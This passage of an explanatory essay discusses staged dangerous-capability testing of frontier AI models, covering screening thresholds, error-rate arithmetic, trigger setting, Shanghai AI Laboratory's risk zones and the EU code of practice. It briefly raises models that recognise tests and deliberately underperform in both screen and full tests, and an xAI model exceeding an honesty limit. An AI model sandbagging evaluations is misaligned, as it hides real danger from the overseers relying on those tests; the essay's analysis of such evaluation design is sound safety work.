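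These failures weaken the case for a fixed rule, but they don't show that experts predict better. Experts also learn from past cases and can misjudge new ones. Recht says that if new cases are completely unlike old ones, neither the expert nor the formula can predict them well.

Scarce data also helps simple rules less than it seems to. With trial results for only four models, nobody could estimate ten weights, so forecasters would have to use the one-number rule from the earlier example, and its typical error would still be about 18 points. Suppose the four models had virology scores of 20, 35, 44 and 60 percent, and only the last gave novices substantial help. Any cut-off from 45 to 59 percent would classify all four correctly, while xAI's old example of 15 percent would flag all four. xAI didn't fit that number to any trial, so it has no variance, but nobody can tell how large its bias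 is. Trials of models that scored between 44 and 60 would narrow the range of plausible cut-offs, while more trials of much weaker or stronger models would add little.

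## How can a cheap threshold and a tailored suite be used together?

A developer that doesn't know what quiz score indicates that a model is dangerous can still use the quiz as a screen, as in METR's template for companies behind the frontier. Models that score below a low cut-off can proceed, and the rest get tailored tests with serious elicitation. The cut-off only has to be low enough that very few dangerous models score below it.

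Weak elicitation does less harm in a screen than in a final test. If even excellent elicitation couldn't make a model at the cut-off dangerous, the developer can safely postpone full testing. Full testing still has to begin before any model becomes dangerous, so the developer must either have the full tests ready when a model first crosses the cut-off or be willing to stop while it builds them.

A screen can also use easier tasks. A model that can't exploit a known flaw in an unprotected program is very unlikely to exploit an unknown flaw in a protected one. Easy tasks also reveal differences between weak models that a very hard test can miss, since a model that is close to succeeding and one that is nowhere near may both score zero on the hard test.

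### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a similar scheme to 18 models and seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion. A *red line* marks an outcome that the laboratory considers intolerable. A *yellow line* is an early warning, defined by a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. The lines divide models into three zones:

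| Zone | What should happen to the model |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine release, with continued monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| Red | No further development or release until safeguards reduce the risk enough |

No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking, but most did for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said firmer conclusions would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. This result is useful for a screen because it shows where more effort is needed. But the three zones don't specify what to do with a model while its zone is uncertain, and all 18 models were already available to users.

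The hacking tests included Cybench, with fairly light elicitation. Each model had one run at each of the 40 challenges, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer. The highest score was 25 percent. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen-3-32b, an open model from Alibaba, raised its score from 5 to 17.5 percent. A screen should include a change this easy and effective, rather than rely on a low cut-off to make up for leaving it out.

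The results give some support to screening by general ability. The laboratory combined ordinary benchmarks and cybersecurity quizzes into a capability score from 0 to 1, and models below 0.4 solved almost none of the Cybench challenges. However, it scored each model relative to the best and worst in the group. Adding a stronger model would lower the others' scores, so a cut-off of 0.4 would correspond to a different level of ability as models improved.

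### Twenty models and two tests

The work a screen saves and the number of dangerous models it misses depend on error rates that nobody has measured for AI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 2 of 20 models are dangerous. The screen flags 95 percent of dangerous models and clears 60 percent of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.9 dangerous models and 7.2 safe ones, so about 9 go on to full testing. The full tests correctly classify 90 percent of both dangerous and safe models.

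If the developer acts only when both tests flag a model, it catches 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 percent of the dangerous models. If it acts when either test flags one, it misses only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 percent of them.

| Rule for acting | Full tests needed | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen flags the model | 0 | 95% | 7.2 |
| The full tests flag it | 20 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Both flag it | 9.1 | 85.5% | 0.7 |
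| Either flags it | 10.9 | 99.5% | 8.3 |

Staged testing follows the "both" rule, since models that pass the screen never get the full tests. It needs fewer than half as many full tests as testing every model and raises fewer false alarms, but it also misses more dangerous models. If each full test takes a month, staged testing saves about 11 months of a team's time. A better screen could raise the share of dangerous models caught to at most 90 percent, because the full tests would still miss one in ten.

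The "either" rule catches nearly every dangerous model but flags almost half of the safe ones. It requires about 11 full tests instead of 20, because the screen flags nine models and the developer will act on those whatever a full test would show. The Bank of England researchers used the same kind of rule for their three ratios.

### When a flag should lead to action

Which rule is better depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model costs pM on average, and restricting it costs (1 − p)F. Restricting it is therefore cheaper when

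p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. The next table gives that probability after each combination of results in the example.

| Screen | Full tests | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | 70% |
| Flagged | Cleared | 2.8% |
| Cleared | Not run | 0.9% |
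| Cleared | Flagged | 7.7% |
| Cleared | Cleared | 0.1% |

With these figures, the full tests can't change the decision about a model that the screen has flagged, so there is no reason to pay for them. Even if they clear the model, it still has a 2.8 percent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough that the developer should restrict it. The full tests would have to catch more than about 93 percent of dangerous models before a clean result could justify releasing a flagged model. With the error rates in the example, the "either" rule has the lowest expected loss of the four rules, leaving aside the cost of testing. If a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict a model when its chance of being dangerous is above 9 percent, and staged testing then has the lowest expected loss.

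A false alarm that leads to extra monitoring costs less than one that cancels a release, so monitoring is worthwhile at a lower probability of danger. This is a good reason to have a yellow zone as well as a red one. But the formula holds only if the response prevents all of the harm. If monitoring prevents only half of it, the 2 percent limit rises to about 4 percent.

### Shared blind spots

All these calculations assume that the two tests make independent errors, so a dangerous model that gets past the screen is no more likely than any other dangerous model to get past the full tests. This may well be false, because a model that recognises tests and holds back could do so in both. The testers might also overlook the same threat in both tests, or use a version of the model that still refuses dangerous requests in both.

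In the worst case, the full tests miss every dangerous model that the screen misses. The "either" rule then catches no more dangerous models than the screen alone, 95 percent instead of 99.5. A model that passes both tests has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, ten times the figure in the table. Staged testing, however, would catch 90 percent instead of 85.5, because the screen would miss only models that the full tests would also miss.

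A developer can look for the screen's mistakes by fully testing a random sample of the models it cleared, but a small sample gives only weak evidence. If ten such models all test as safe, the share of dangerous models among those cleared could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This check also can't reveal dangers that both the screen and the full tests miss. Finding those requires other evidence, such as a laboratory trial, a real incident or tests from a team that worked separately.

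### Where to put the trigger

The trigger for full testing has to allow for progress before the next test and for whatever the screen failed to bring out:

trigger = danger level ÷ (growth before the next test × possible gain from elicitation × measurement error)

Suppose that models become dangerous when they can complete 16-hour tasks, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months. If tests are four months apart, the task length of a developer's best model could double between tests. If better elicitation could double it again, the trigger must be a quarter of the danger level, or 4 hours. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of 1.5, the trigger falls to about 2.7 hours.

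| Change to the 4-hour example | New trigger |
|---|---|
| Measurement may be too low by a factor of 1.5 | 2.7 hours |
| Tests six months apart | 2.8 hours |
| Better elicitation multiplies task length by 7 | 1.1 hours |
| Task length doubles every seven months | 5.4 hours |

The factor of 7 is realistic for a screen with a small budget, since AISI found a gain of about that size on hacking tasks when it increased the number of tokens. The growth rate is just as uncertain. The Shanghai laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), cites a doubling time of about seven months for general tasks. A developer that relied on this figure would set the trigger at 5.4 hours. If task length instead doubled every four months, then by the next test the successor to a model just below the trigger could be capable of 21-hour tasks with good elicitation.

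Testing more often allows a higher trigger. Under METR's template, developers repeat the full tests at least every six months, or sooner if a new model's effective computation (training computation adjusted for better methods) is four times that of the last model tested. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* recommends assessing a model in development at each doubling of effective computation. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the margin must cover all the improvements other people might make.

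Dividing by a factor works for task length, but a quarter of a 60 percent score on the virology quiz has no comparable meaning. To set a trigger on the quiz, a developer would need to know how much scores usually rise with time and elicitation. A low enough trigger will also flag every leading model, so the screen will save work only on smaller models and for companies behind the frontier.

### What the EU code asks for

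The EU's code of practice combines light and full tests. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary. The code's safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, concerns only providers of the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the code agree to run light tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. They choose and justify the trigger points in advance, using measures such as time, training computation or the number of people with access. The results can lead to a broader or deeper assessment. But passing the light tests doesn't excuse a company from a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, so the code is stricter in this respect than the staged design in the example.

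In the full assessment, elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could do and the tools and software that customers are likely to use. Testers must also try to minimise the risk of sandbagging. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for enough staff and computing power to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. It also normally requires outside evaluators.

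Companies must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so two companies could set very different triggers for the same danger level and both claim to comply. For their most capable models, companies must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. They must update it sooner if new evidence seriously undermines the earlier tests or if testing methods improve substantially.

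Light benchmarks can reduce these duties when a new model resembles one that has already passed. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk, and the company has no other reason to expect more danger. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. The code lets companies disregard small score increases that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, ten increases of 2 points would add up to 20 without any single comparison showing a large change. Comparing every model with the same original reference would prevent this.

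There has been little time to see how the code works under enforcement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, and a year later for models released before August 2025.

### How staged testing can fail

An outdated screen can flag too many safe models or clear dangerous ones. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. This would waste effort on safe models. Clearing dangerous models is worse, and a screen can start doing so without any change to the test if users find better ways to elicit a model's ability. New kinds of attack can also make the full tests out of date. Liu and colleagues report adding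 17 simulated attack scenarios to the laboratory's original 15, only seven months after the first version.

Staged testing also fails if nobody has agreed what to do after a flag. xAI's coding model exceeded the company's honesty limit, and xAI released it anyway. Under METR's template, a company that can't confirm within four weeks of starting full tests that its security matches the model's abilities must halt further frontier development until it can. The EU code asks companies to describe in advance the safeguards they would need at each risk tier. A developer could also commit to treating a flagged model as dangerous until the full tests are complete, so that delaying the tests would never make release easier.

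Even with an agreed action, a developer that wants to release a flagged model has a reason to keep testing until it gets a clean result. In the example, a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing the full tests. If the developer can run them three times and count only the cleanest result, the chance rises to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), assuming the runs are independent. The developer can limit this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and reporting all of them. If it decides that the trigger was too low, it should raise the trigger only for later models and publicly explain why.
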